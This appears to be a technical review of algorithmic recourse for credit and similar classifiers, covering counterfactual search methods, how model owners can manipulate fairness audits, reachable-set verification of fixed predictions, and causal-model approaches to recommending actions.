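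MACE found an answer for everyone in the experiments, and its answers were closer to the original inputs than those of earlier methods, by an average of 70% on census data, 75% on credit data and 21% on data about reoffending. But it can be slow. It usually took seconds for logistic regression and up to a couple of minutes for tree-based models, but for a neural network with only two layers of 10 neurons, average times ranged from about a minute to over 12 hours, depending on the dataset, the distance measure and the precision.

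For linear models, exact search is much faster. Ustun and colleagues list the possible changes to each feature, such as having one fewer credit card, and give each change a penalty. They then solve an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, to find the changes that flip the decision with the lowest total penalty, using at most one change per feature. This takes less than a tenth of a second. If no combination of the listed changes works, the solver proves it, as the next section explains.

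To produce a list of options, the program finds the smallest change that flips the prediction, forbids that combination of features, and runs again. One refused applicant could get credit by raising her latest payment from $0 to $790. Alternatively, she could pay $515 and have two months with a zero balance instead of one. Ustun and colleagues warn that an applicant who follows such a list can still be refused if she unknowingly changes a feature that isn't on it.

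They measure how hard a change is using percentiles of the population instead of raw units. One version adds up logarithms, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as over six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Another counts only the largest percentile change to any feature, which is convenient for audits. If the easiest change that gets someone approved scores 0.25, every way of getting approved moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles.

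Ustun and colleagues used this second cost to compare two credit models, one of which had no training data from people under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of applicants. For refused young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the model with full data and 0.66 under the other. Young adults refused by the model with missing data could still get approved, but typically only through a drastic change.

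### Comparing the methods

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, ran 11 search methods on the same three datasets, using logistic regression and a small neural network as the models. These are some of their results for the neural network on a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, where age was the one feature that the methods should not have changed:

| Method | Flipped the prediction | Changed age | Unneeded changes per answer | Neighbours approved | Seconds |
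|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100% | 71% | 6.6 | 58% | 0.02 |
| DiCE | 100% | 27% | 0.6 | 90% | 0.28 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 17% | 6.6 | 40% | 0.01 |
| FACE | 100% | 98% | 9.0 | 98% | 15.87 |
| Integer program with LIME | 7% | 29% | 0 | 89% | 0.55 |

A change is unnecessary if the person could undo it and still get approved. "Neighbours approved" is the share of the five most similar real people that the model approves, so a low figure suggests an isolated answer. Growing Spheres tries random points at increasing distances until one flips the prediction.

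Pawelczyk and colleagues found no overall winner. Of these five methods, FACE gave answers with the most approved neighbours, but it was by far the slowest. It also changed almost everyone's age, partly because their version could only hold yes-or-no features fixed. The last row shows the results of applying Ustun and colleagues' program to a straight-line approximation of the neural network from LIME. This rarely flipped the prediction, presumably because the approximation was poor by the time the search reached the boundary.

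The results also depend on the data. On census data, Wachter's method flipped the neural network's prediction only half the time. REVISE, a method that searches for realistic answers, got only 20% of neighbours approved on the same data, compared with 71% for DiCE, which doesn't model how features go together.

Recent work still builds on these methods. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) compares DiCE with a modified version meant to give more stable answers. It trained models on ordinary data and tested how well they classified each version's answers. The models performed notably worse on DiCE's answers and did better on the new version's, although the new version took longer to run with one of the software libraries. This test is narrower than CARLA's because it compares one method with its own modification. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) includes DiCE in its review of explanation tools,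 along with CFNOW, which first finds any change that flips the prediction and then improves it.

Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, argue that existing methods can produce realistic answers that require only small changes, but often suggest infeasible ones, such as changing one's race to get a job. Their method combines rules from experts with constraints that it infers from the data. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes reasons that are sufficient for a different prediction from reasons that are necessary for one, and finds that nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons. For example, earning 0.5 more is sufficient for the applicant to get her loan, but it isn't necessary, because she could spend less instead.

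### Models that mislead the search

Auditors sometimes use these searches to check whether a model treats two groups equally. If refused women have to change much more than refused men to get approved, the model may be unfair. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest model owner could pass this check by training a model so that the search gives misleading answers.

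Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on German credit records and on data about crime in American communities. In the crime data, they compared majority-black communities with all others, and the favourable prediction was a low risk of violent crime. With Wachter's method, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. But when they added one small, fixed change to the other communities' records before running the search, the average for those communities fell to 1.8. The model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, at 80.9% compared with 81.2%.

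The trick relies on local minima. From the original record, the search moves downhill to a distant answer, while from the slightly altered record it finds a near one. Slack and colleagues measured both distances from the original record, so the near answer was also available from there, but the search missed it. The effect was smaller in the credit data, where the trick roughly halved the distance for men. The trick also worked against DiCE.

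Starting the search from a randomly altered record reduced the gap from twentyfold to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy also fell, to about 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller model helped too. An exact search would find the smallest change, but it may be too slow to use. MACE sometimes took hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons, and the networks that Slack and colleagues manipulated had 800.

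### From a changed feature to an action

Even a search done honestly and exactly may not give a useful answer. Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions that people easily overlook when they treat these explanations as advice.

How much a feature varies across a population doesn't show how hard it is for one person to change, but searches commonly compare features only by their spread in the training data, as the MAD-weighted distance does. If rents vary widely between cities, this distance will count a large cut in rent as a small change, even for an applicant who can't move.

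The explanations also ignore the effects that changing a feature has outside the decision. The applicant could lower her expenditure by cancelling her health insurance, which carries no penalty in the lender's model but might do her serious harm in other ways.

Three further assumptions concern the model. It has to stay the same until she reapplies, but lenders retrain their models. It should also be monotonic, so that going further in the recommended direction never hurts. The loan rule is monotonic, but another model might approve an income of 1.5 and refuse one of 1.8. Finally, the outcome should be yes or no. If the lender also sets interest rates, an applicant who barely reaches the boundary might get a loan at a rate she can't afford.

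The most basic assumption is that a change in a feature clearly corresponds to an action. But one action can change several features, as with the better-paid job in a more expensive city. The search measures the change in each feature separately, so the smallest change it finds may not match the result of any action the applicant could take. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that methods that treat features as independent underestimate how hard a change would be for a real person.

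Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent and defended the choice. Accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and the researchers wanted to see how much they could do without one. They also wanted to help people find mistakes in their records, and independence is a reasonable assumption for that purpose. If the lender entered the applicant's income as 1 when it was really 1.5, correcting the entry gets her the loan and leaves her expenditure at 0.5.

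## Testing whether any possible action can change the prediction

When a search finds no way to get an applicant approved, either no way exists or the search missed it. Searches that use gradient descent can overlook real options, and so can searches that use past records. When DiCE finds nothing, it shows an error message with a suggestion to try different parameters, and the applicant still doesn't know whether to keep looking.

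In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) measured how often DiCE fails because no action would work, and how often it misses one that would. They ran it on people refused credit by XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For 42.7% of the people in one dataset, DiCE found no action that would lead to approval. About half of those people could have got approved, but no action would have worked for the rest. Kothari and colleagues call telling these cases apart recourse verification.

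### Action sets and reachable sets

An action *a* is a list of changes, one for each feature, that turns a person's current features *x* into *x* + *a*. The action set A(x) contains every action open to that person, including doing nothing. The reachable set contains every point those actions lead to:

R(x) = { x + a : a is in A(x) }

A refused person has a fixed prediction if the model refuses every point in this set.

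Suppose the refused applicant, with income 1 and expenditure 0.5, can add 0.1 or 0.2 to her income by working extra shifts, and can cut her expenditure by 0.1 or 0.2. With three possible incomes and three possible expenditures, her reachable set has nine points. The best is (1.2, 0.3), which scores 0.9, so the lender refuses her at all nine. A search without these limits would still recommend (1.25, 0.25). If she could cut her expenditure by another 0.1, she would score exactly 1 and get the loan, so the result depends on the action set as well as the model.

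A verification method returns yes if it finds a reachable point with the desired prediction, and no if it proves that none exists. It abstains if it has checked only some of the reachable points and none of those has the desired prediction.

### Listing every reachable point

The algorithm of Kothari and colleagues builds the reachable set one point at a time:

1. Start a list with the person's current features.
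2. Find the smallest unused action in the action set, measured by the sum of its absolute changes.
3. Add the point it leads to, and exclude that action from later rounds.
4. Repeat until no action is left.
5. Run the model on every point in the list.

The second step uses integer programming, as Ustun and colleagues did to find the easiest change. Here the program includes the limits on the person's actions but not the model, so an auditor can reuse the same list of actions for any number of models, including ones the auditor can query but not inspect. For the applicant, the solver starts with a change of 0.1 to one feature and ends with a change of 0.2 to both. After finding eight actions, it proves that there are no others.

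Reachable sets grow quickly with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features that a person can change freely have over a billion combinations. The algorithm therefore splits the features into groups that don't constrain each other, lists the possibilities for each group, and combines them. An auditor can also stop before the list is complete. One approved point is enough to show that the person can change the prediction, but if the partial list has none, the method has to abstain. Kothari and colleagues suggest making partial lists for everyone first, and completing them only for the people still undecided.

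The integer program can encode these kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Features involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | One | The number of dependants stays the same |
| One direction only | One | A first-time applicant can become a repeat applicant, but not the reverse |
| Whole numbers within limits | One | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts |
| Categories | Several | Nobody is both married and single |
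| Ordered levels | Several | An income above $5,000 is also above $3,000 |
| Logical links | Several | Someone without a job works 0 hours a week |
| Fixed side effects | Several | Two more years of account history make a person two years older |

### An accurate model that nobody in one group can satisfy

Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 past borrowers and two features: whether the person has applied before, and whether they are 60 or over. Both can change from no to yes, but not back.

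| Applied before | 60 or over | Defaulted | Repaid | Most accurate prediction | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve | All four rows |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve | This row and the last |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve | This row and the last |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse | This row only |

The most accurate model predicts the more common outcome in each row. Approving everyone would produce 60 errors, and refusing the repeat applicants aged 60 or over would reduce this to 48. But the 42 people refused can't leave that group, and 15 of them would have repaid. The lender may never discover these 15 mistakes, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them.

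We can sometimes prove that a person has recourse without running the model on their reachable set. Suppose that 15 of the 90 people who repaid have features that the person could reach. If a model wrongly refuses fewer than 15 of the 90, it must approve at least one of those 15 reachable profiles, so the person has recourse. The most accurate model in the example wrongly refuses exactly 15, which is one too many for this proof to apply.

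### Fixed predictions in loan data

Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three public credit datasets. They converted continuous features such as income into ranges, and imposed only constraints that apply to everyone, such as not getting younger. These are the percentages of refused people whose predictions were fixed:

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
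|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

A person's reachable set is the same whichever model the lender uses, so the differences within each row come from the models. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked borrowers by risk about equally well, so a lender could leave fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, but it was noticeably worse at ranking borrowers.

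Training details may also affect how many people have fixed predictions. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on the FICO data and found that 53.1% of refused people had fixed predictions. Their figures for the other two kinds of model match those of Kothari and colleagues, so the difference in the XGBoost results probably comes from how each team trained that model.

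### Loopholes and blindspots

Kothari and colleagues then checked the answers of two existing search tools against the complete reachable sets. They call an answer a loophole if it breaks the constraints on the person's actions. For example, a tool might tell someone to add two years of account history without getting any older. A blindspot is a failure to find an action for someone who has one. With logistic regression, the tools made these errors for the following percentages of refused people:

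| Dataset | Ustun and colleagues: loopholes | Ustun and colleagues: blindspots | DiCE: loopholes | DiCE: blindspots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| German credit | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

Both tools could enforce limits on single features, so the loopholes came from constraints that link several features. The program by Ustun and colleagues can prove that no combination of its listed changes works, which helps explain why it had so few blindspots. But some of those combinations can be impossible to achieve. On the FICO data, the program suggested an action to 85.9% of refused people, although only 77.8% had one they could take. When the experimenters also let features move in either direction, the share who received a suggestion rose to 99.9%.

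Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots because they look like ordinary advice. They can be hard to notice when a suggestion changes many features, and for XGBoost on the FICO data, about 27% of people received a suggestion that changed at least five at once. A lender can remove loopholes by using the integer program to check whether each suggested point is reachable and discarding those that are not, but this doesn't show whether the person has any other option.

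The reachable sets in these experiments also include points that some people can't reach, because the experiments apply only the limits that everybody shares, and real people face more. Extra limits can only remove points, so a prediction that the test finds to be fixed stays fixed for a real person, but someone who has recourse according to the test may have none in practice. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to identify harmful models, not to certify that a model is safe.

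### Checking whole regions

An audit of past applicants can miss people who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead check every possible person in a region, such as all applicants of a given age and sex. They call a region responsive if everyone in it has recourse and confined if nobody does.

The ReVer method looks for the largest confined box, where a box is a region defined by a range for each feature. To prove that a box is confined, it shows that the limits on people's actions contradict the condition for approval. Suppose that nobody in some region can raise their income above 1.2 or cut their expenditure below 0.3. Their income minus expenditure is then at most 0.9, but approval requires at least 1. This calculation covers everyone in the region, including people who aren't in any dataset.

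Lawless and colleagues used features that nobody can change to divide the possible people in the FICO data into 155 regions. Checking only the people in the training data suggested that 91.6% of the regions were responsive, but only 54.2% were. In the 37.4% of regions wrongly labeled responsive, this check missed at least one possible applicant with a fixed prediction. Most of these applicants must be rare, because they appeared in the test data in only 1.9% of regions. On a small dataset of Twitter accounts, both figures were 15%.

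ReVer took under five seconds per region on average, but it only works for linear classifiers. Extending it to models made of many trees would require solving a much larger optimisation problem.

ReVer needs no data about people, so outsiders can use it on any published linear model. Lawless and colleagues applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score, which adds up points for 37 features and rates anyone under 5 points as low-risk. They held age and gender fixed and allowed everything in the criminal record to change. People can't erase their convictions, but this tests whether age and gender alone can rule out a low-risk rating. ReVer found two age and gender groups whose members would not be rated low-risk even with a clean record.

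One of them was every male defendant under 21, according to *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that third parties had audited the score periodically without catching the problem, even though the score was simple enough for experts to read.

### Sampling the reachable set

Listing every reachable point is impossible if features such as income can take any value, so *Responsiveness Verification* draws reachable points at random and measures the share that get the desired prediction. It can also account for an action's uncertain side effects on other features by drawing those changes from a probability distribution that the auditor supplies.

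Suppose an auditor randomly samples 29 of the points one person can reach, and the model refuses them all. If at least 10% of the reachable points led to approval, the chance of 29 refusals would be at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. The auditor can therefore conclude, at the usual 5% level, that fewer than 10% of the reachable points lead to approval. Showing that fewer than 1% do would take 299 refusals in a row.

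Cheon and colleagues tested this on the German credit data, where they could compare the samples with complete lists of reachable points. Using 30 points per person, they detected 88% of the unresponsive predictions, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But a sample can't prove that a prediction is fixed. If one reachable point in a thousand leads to approval, 299 random points will probably miss it, even though the person could reach it if told about it.

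The researchers also trained models to predict which of 29,400 defendants would be rearrested within three years of release. For 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, the test found that no allowed change would alter the prediction, even clearing their criminal history. To find out why, the researchers removed one constraint at a time and repeated the test. Allowing age at release or record of drug abuse to change made the largest difference, so the model was relying on those features more than on criminal history for this group.

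### Scoring one feature at a time

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* uses reachable sets to find which single features are worth changing. A feature's score is the share of possible changes to it that get the person approved, once any side effects of those changes are included.

In one invented example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero would get the applicant approved, but reducing it to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

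If every feature scores 0, the prediction is either fixed or can be changed only by making several changes at once. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 22.2% of refused people had fixed predictions and 36.8% needed several changes at once. A lender could tell people which case applies to them instead of sending a list of features that won't help. Cheon and colleagues also suggest notifying developers or regulators about the fixed predictions.

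The score counts all possible changes equally, so it isn't the person's real chance of success. Even when a feature has a positive score, the person needs to know how far to change it. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have got them approved, but reducing it further, to 55%, would not.

### When a fixed prediction is desirable

A social network that detects automated accounts does not want them to evade detection by changing their behaviour. Here the action set describes what an attacker could do, and the detector has a weakness if recourse verification finds an action in that set that changes the prediction. The same applies to other kinds of content moderation.

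In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a model to detect Twitter bots. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random bot above a random human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| How they chose the model | Predictions open to gaming, according to the check | Actually open to gaming | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
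| Use only features that accounts can't change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Test against a simplified set of actions | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Test against the full constraints | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Removing every changeable feature stopped gaming but left a model only slightly better than guessing. Testing against the full constraints identified a model that was much harder to game and still fairly accurate. The simplified test was arguably worse than no test, because a model that bots could easily fool passed it.

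### Each person's own limits

One applicant may be able to find a better-paid job, while another can't because they care for a parent. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard limits, which rule out changing a feature, from soft ones, which make some changes more difficult than others. It proposes asking people about both before searching for changes to recommend. In the simplest version, people sort features into those they can change and those they can't. They could also rank the changeable ones by difficulty or rate each on a scale.

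Budde and colleagues estimated the effect of hard limits on which features people can change, using artificial loan data with four changeable features (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount). Their search used the exact effects of the features on each other. It found successful advice for 95.9% of people who could change all four features, 79.6% of those who could change three, 53.9% of those who could change two, and 22.0% of those who could change one.

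Some people for whom the search failed may still have been able to change their prediction, because the search also rejected any profile less typical of the data than the person's current one. Without that rule, it succeeded more often, although success still fell as the limits increased. The researchers chose each person's limits at random instead of asking real people. Still, the drop from 95.9% to 22.0% suggests that an audit using only universal limits could greatly overstate how many people have recourse.

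### Training a model to leave people a way out

Once an audit finds fixed predictions, the developer can choose another model or remove the features responsible. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a recourse requirement into training. The method is for models that add decision trees one at a time, such as XGBoost. The developer sets the share of refused people who should have recourse and the maximum effort it may take, measured in percentiles of the population.

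During training, CERBO keeps a region of reachable points for each person, along with a minimum score that the model is guaranteed to give anywhere in that region. If that score is high enough for approval, the person has certified recourse. After adding each tree, CERBO calculates the share of refused people who have certified recourse. It then gives recourse more weight if the share is below the target and less if it is above. The developer trains several models this way, tests them on new people, and deploys the most accurate one that meets the target with a statistical margin.

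Hossain and colleagues tried this on six datasets with two effort limits each. They could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of the 12 settings, while RABIT, the earlier method, could do so in 2. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. On FICO data with the stricter limit, XGBoost was 72.8% accurate, but a search found recourse for only 9% of the people it refused. A CERBO model was 71.9% accurate and gave recourse to 91%. The guarantee assumes that future applicants resemble the people used to test the models, so a lender that enters a new market would have to test again.

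A CERBO certificate proves that someone has recourse, but people without one may have recourse too. When the researchers checked a sample of refused people with an exact solver, 79% had recourse under CERBO's models, while the certificates covered only 57%.

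## Following an action through a causal model

The audits of reachable sets handled side effects with rules written in advance. A structural causal model (SCM) calculates side effects from equations, one for each feature. Anyone who knows the equations can work out how a raise affects an applicant's expenditure, then apply the lender's rule to the new income and expenditure.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

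An SCM, as Plečko defines it, consists of:

- observed variables, such as income and expenditure;
- latent variables, which stand for causes outside the model;
- an equation for each observed variable, which produces its value from its direct causes and its latent variables;
- a probability distribution over the latent variables.

The small loan example comes from Plečko's paper, where it has this SCM:

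income = U₁
expenditure = α × income + U₂
approve if income − expenditure ≥ 1

U₁ covers everything that determines the applicant's income, such as her skills and the local job market. The number α is how much her expenditure rises when her income rises by 1. U₂ accounts for the rest of her expenditure and can be negative if she is thrifty. The last equation is the lender's rule, the only equation the lender knows exactly.

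Each equation works in one direction only. Spending more doesn't make anyone earn more, even though we could solve the second equation for income. The SCM's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from income to expenditure, and from both to the decision. Income's descendants are the variables we can reach from it by following arrows. If the latent variables for income and expenditure were related, for example because expensive cities also pay better, the graph would have a two-headed arrow between income and expenditure. The loan example assumes that the latent variables are unrelated.

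An intervention, written do(income = 1.5), replaces the equation for income with "income = 1.5" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Among the other variables, only descendants of income can change as a result. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this as a general property of interventions, which never affect anything upstream. So do(expenditure = 0) changes the decision but not the applicant's income.

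Plečko calls the usual assumption that no feature affects any other "independently manipulable features". In the graph, the only arrows go from each feature to the prediction. In the loan example, this means α is 0.

### A raise in three steps

Finding out what a raise would do for this particular applicant takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose α is 0.5.

1. Infer the latent variables from what we observed. Her income is 1, so U₁ = 1. Her expenditure is 0.5, which is exactly 0.5 × 1, so her personal term U₂ is 0.
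2. Replace the equation of the variable she acts on. If she gets a raise of d, the new equation is income = 1 + d.
3. Recompute everything else. Her expenditure becomes 0.5 × (1 + d) + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5d, and her score becomes 0.5 + 0.5d.

She needs a score of 1, so she needs a raise of 1. The calculation that treated the features as independent gave a raise of 0.5. With that raise, her score would be 0.75 and she would be refused again.

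For any other α, her personal term is 0.5 − α. After the raise, her expenditure is α(1 + d) + 0.5 − α = 0.5 + αd, so her score is 0.5 + d(1 − α). She therefore needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α), as long as α is below 1.

| α | Personal term | Raise needed | New income | New expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
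| 1 | −0.5 | No raise is enough | | |

The better-paid job in a more expensive city raised her income by 0.5 and her expenditure by 0.2, so α is 0.4. If α were 1, she would spend every extra unit she earned, and a raise wouldn't change her score. If α were above 1, each raise would take her further from approval. Cutting her expenditure by 0.5 works whatever α is, because income doesn't depend on expenditure, but she would have to spend nothing.

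In this example, her record fits only one pair of latent values. If it fitted several, the first step would give a probability for each pair, and the third step would give a probability of approval. The calculation assumes that we know α and that her personal term stays the same until she reapplies. We question these assumptions in the next section.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* points out that no experiment can show what would have happened to the same person at the same time under a different action, so the answer has to come from the equations. Budde and colleagues used this three-step procedure in their experiments on each person's own limits.

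### The cheapest action and the nearest profile

A counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there, according to Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. They propose searching for the cheapest set of interventions instead of the nearest approved profile. The search solves

min over A: cost(A; x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

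Here x is the person's current features, h is the lender's model, and A is a set of interventions the person could carry out. F is the whole set of equations, which turns latent values into features. F⁻¹ recovers the latent values from the features, which is the first of the three steps. F_A is F after the interventions in A have replaced some of its equations. The result, x′, is the person's features after acting.

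In one example, a loan applicant has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000. The nearest approved profiles have either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. That increases the total by $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, which is exactly enough, so the applicant needs a raise of about 13% instead of the 33% it would take to reach $100,000.

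Ignoring the link between features made the advice too demanding here, but it can also make the advice fail, as it does for the loan applicant whose expenditure rises with her income. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a farming team that wants to increase its rice yield. An explanation might recommend a higher field, but if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving uphill may not improve the predicted yield.

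They prove a general version of this. Suppose a person changes exactly the features an explanation lists. Setting aside special cases, such as an effect that happens to be flat, the person ends up at the profile in the explanation only if none of those features affects any other. If one does, the person ends up at a different profile, which may or may not be on the right side of the boundary. If all the features are independent, the explanation always works as advice.

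The applicant could still reach the original profile by holding her other features in place. For the loan, she would earn 0.5 more and keep her expenditure at 0.5, written as do(income = 1.5, expenditure = 0.5). An ordinary distance measure counts no change in expenditure, even though living on her old budget in a more expensive city could be harder than getting the raise. Karimi and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring this effort. But the formula in their own experiments adds up only the sizes of the changes, so it also assigns no effort to holding a feature still. A lender using their method would have to add a term for that effort.

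They also prove that the lowest-cost action never has a higher cost than the action taken from the nearest profile. This follows almost immediately from the definition, because the search already includes that action if the person can carry it out. The size of the difference depends on the data. For the applicant with the $75,000 salary, the older method recommended $5,000 more in savings, and the $10,000 raise had about half the cost, with each change measured relative to the feature's range.

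Karimi and colleagues then used four features from the German credit data: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. They assumed that gender and age affect the amount and that the amount affects the period, and fitted these relationships with linear regression. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest approved profile was the same except that he was 38, so the advice was to wait six years. The easiest action was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort than waiting six years.

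For 50 people who were refused loans, the actions from the older methods took on average 39% more effort than the least demanding ones when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the fitted equations being correct, and effort was calculated with a formula instead of by asking people. A different formula could rate six years of waiting as much more effort, or treat an $800 smaller loan as useless to someone who needs the whole amount.

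The search can also be slow because a person could act on any combination of features. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) note in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* that n features have 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty features have over a million.

Few early methods looked for actions, perhaps for this reason and because doing so requires a causal model. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, reviewed more than 50 technical papers and found that the vast majority looked for profiles. They separate the question "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" from the question of what actions would have produced that profile. Finding the nearest profile answers only the first question, while finding the action that takes the least effort answers both, because the causal model's equations also give the resulting profile.

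### Replacing an equation or adding to it

The intervention do(expenditure = 0.25) cuts the link between income and expenditure. It describes someone who fixes a budget and sticks to it however much she earns. Most people who cut their spending do something more like cancelling a subscription, after which the rest of their spending still rises with their income. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention. It keeps the equation and adds a fixed amount to it, so a cut of c gives

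expenditure = α × income + U₂ − c

Whether advice works can depend on this distinction. The nearest approved point by straight-line distance was an income of 1.25 and an expenditure of 0.25. Suppose α is 0.5, and the applicant earns 0.25 more and cancels subscriptions worth 0.25. The raise also increases her expenditure by 0.125, so she ends up spending 0.375. Her score is 0.875, and the lender refuses her. If she had instead fixed her budget at 0.25, she would have been approved.

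Sometimes the person can choose which kind of intervention to make. A farming team could accept the lower temperature of a higher field, or build a greenhouse and set the temperature. In other cases only one kind is possible. An insulin injection adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but can't switch off the body's own regulation of it. The SCM doesn't determine which kind of intervention an action is, so someone who knows the subject has to decide that before running the search.

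A causal model also separates features that people can't change at all from features they can change only indirectly. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise if they save more. A search that assumes independent features has to either freeze the score or treat it as directly editable. A causal search can forbid interventions on the score and still let it change with savings. For a feature that must never change, Karimi and colleagues require the search to leave all of its causes alone as well.

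One real-world action can also replace several equations. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a new job changes both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues treat each action as an intervention on one variable and leave actions that intervene on several for later work.

### Old records and new circumstances

It is tempting to skip the first of the three steps. We could set the features that the applicant acts on, keep the other values in her file, and ask how likely approval is for someone with that combination. Plečko uses an example with four yes-or-no features to show how wrong this can be. The original is abstract, but we can give the features meanings:

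| Feature | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Bank account | U₁ is yes |
| Owns a home | U₂ is yes |
| Good payment record | She has a bank account and U₃ is yes |
| Collateral | She owns a home or U₄ is yes |

Each latent variable is yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. U₃ could represent whether she pays reliably. The lender approves anyone with at least three yeses.

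An applicant has no bank account, collateral, home, or good payment record. She plans to open a bank account and obtain collateral, which would give her two of the four. She still won't own a home, so the decision depends on whether she will have a good payment record, which depends on U₃.

Her file shows no good payment record, but without a bank account she couldn't have had one, however reliable she was. The file therefore gives no information about U₃, and her chance of approval is 1/2. This is the counterfactual answer, found by inferring the latent variables from her old record before applying the action.

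The shortcut instead computes the probability of approval for people who, after the intervention, have a bank account and collateral but no home and no good payment record. Anyone who has an account but no good payment record must be an unreliable payer. All of these people have exactly two yeses, so the probability is 0. The shortcut treats an observation made before the action as if it had been made afterwards.

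Ignoring her file doesn't work either. If everyone opened an account and obtained collateral, the lender would approve the 3/4 who owned a home or paid reliably. This figure is too high for her because it includes homeowners.

In the simpler loan example, taking the shortcut is the same mistake as assuming that features are independent. With α at 0.5, the shortcut combines the applicant's income after the raise (1.5) with her expenditure before it (0.5), and predicts approval. The three steps update her expenditure to 0.75 and predict a refusal. So the shortcut can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Discarding her old expenditure wouldn't fix this, because it is the only evidence about her personal term. In Plečko's version of the example, personal terms follow a bell curve centred on 0, so an income of 2 would get half of all people approved. The applicant's record shows that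 her term is exactly 0, which is just low enough for approval at that income.

### Changing the background instead of the equations

Every calculation so far has kept the latent variables fixed and replaced an equation. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) instead keep all the equations and suppose that the latent variables, which represent background conditions, had been different.

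They illustrate the difference with a well-known example from Judea Pearl. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? An intervention changes only that rifleman's behaviour, perhaps because his gun jammed. The second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Under backtracking, everyone follows orders as usual, so the first rifleman would have held his fire only if the court had given no order. In that case, the second would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

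The two methods can disagree about loans as well. Suppose α is 0.5 and we ask what the applicant's score would have been if her expenditure had been 0.75 instead of 0.5.

| What we suppose was different | Income | Personal term | Expenditure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on expenditure | 1 | 0, no longer used | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Backtracking, personal term only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
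| Backtracking, income only | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Backtracking, smallest change to both | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Her actual score is 0.5, and it falls if she decides to spend more. But if we learn that someone like her spends more, that person may well earn more too, and could have a higher score. The last row minimises the sum of the squared changes to the two latent variables.

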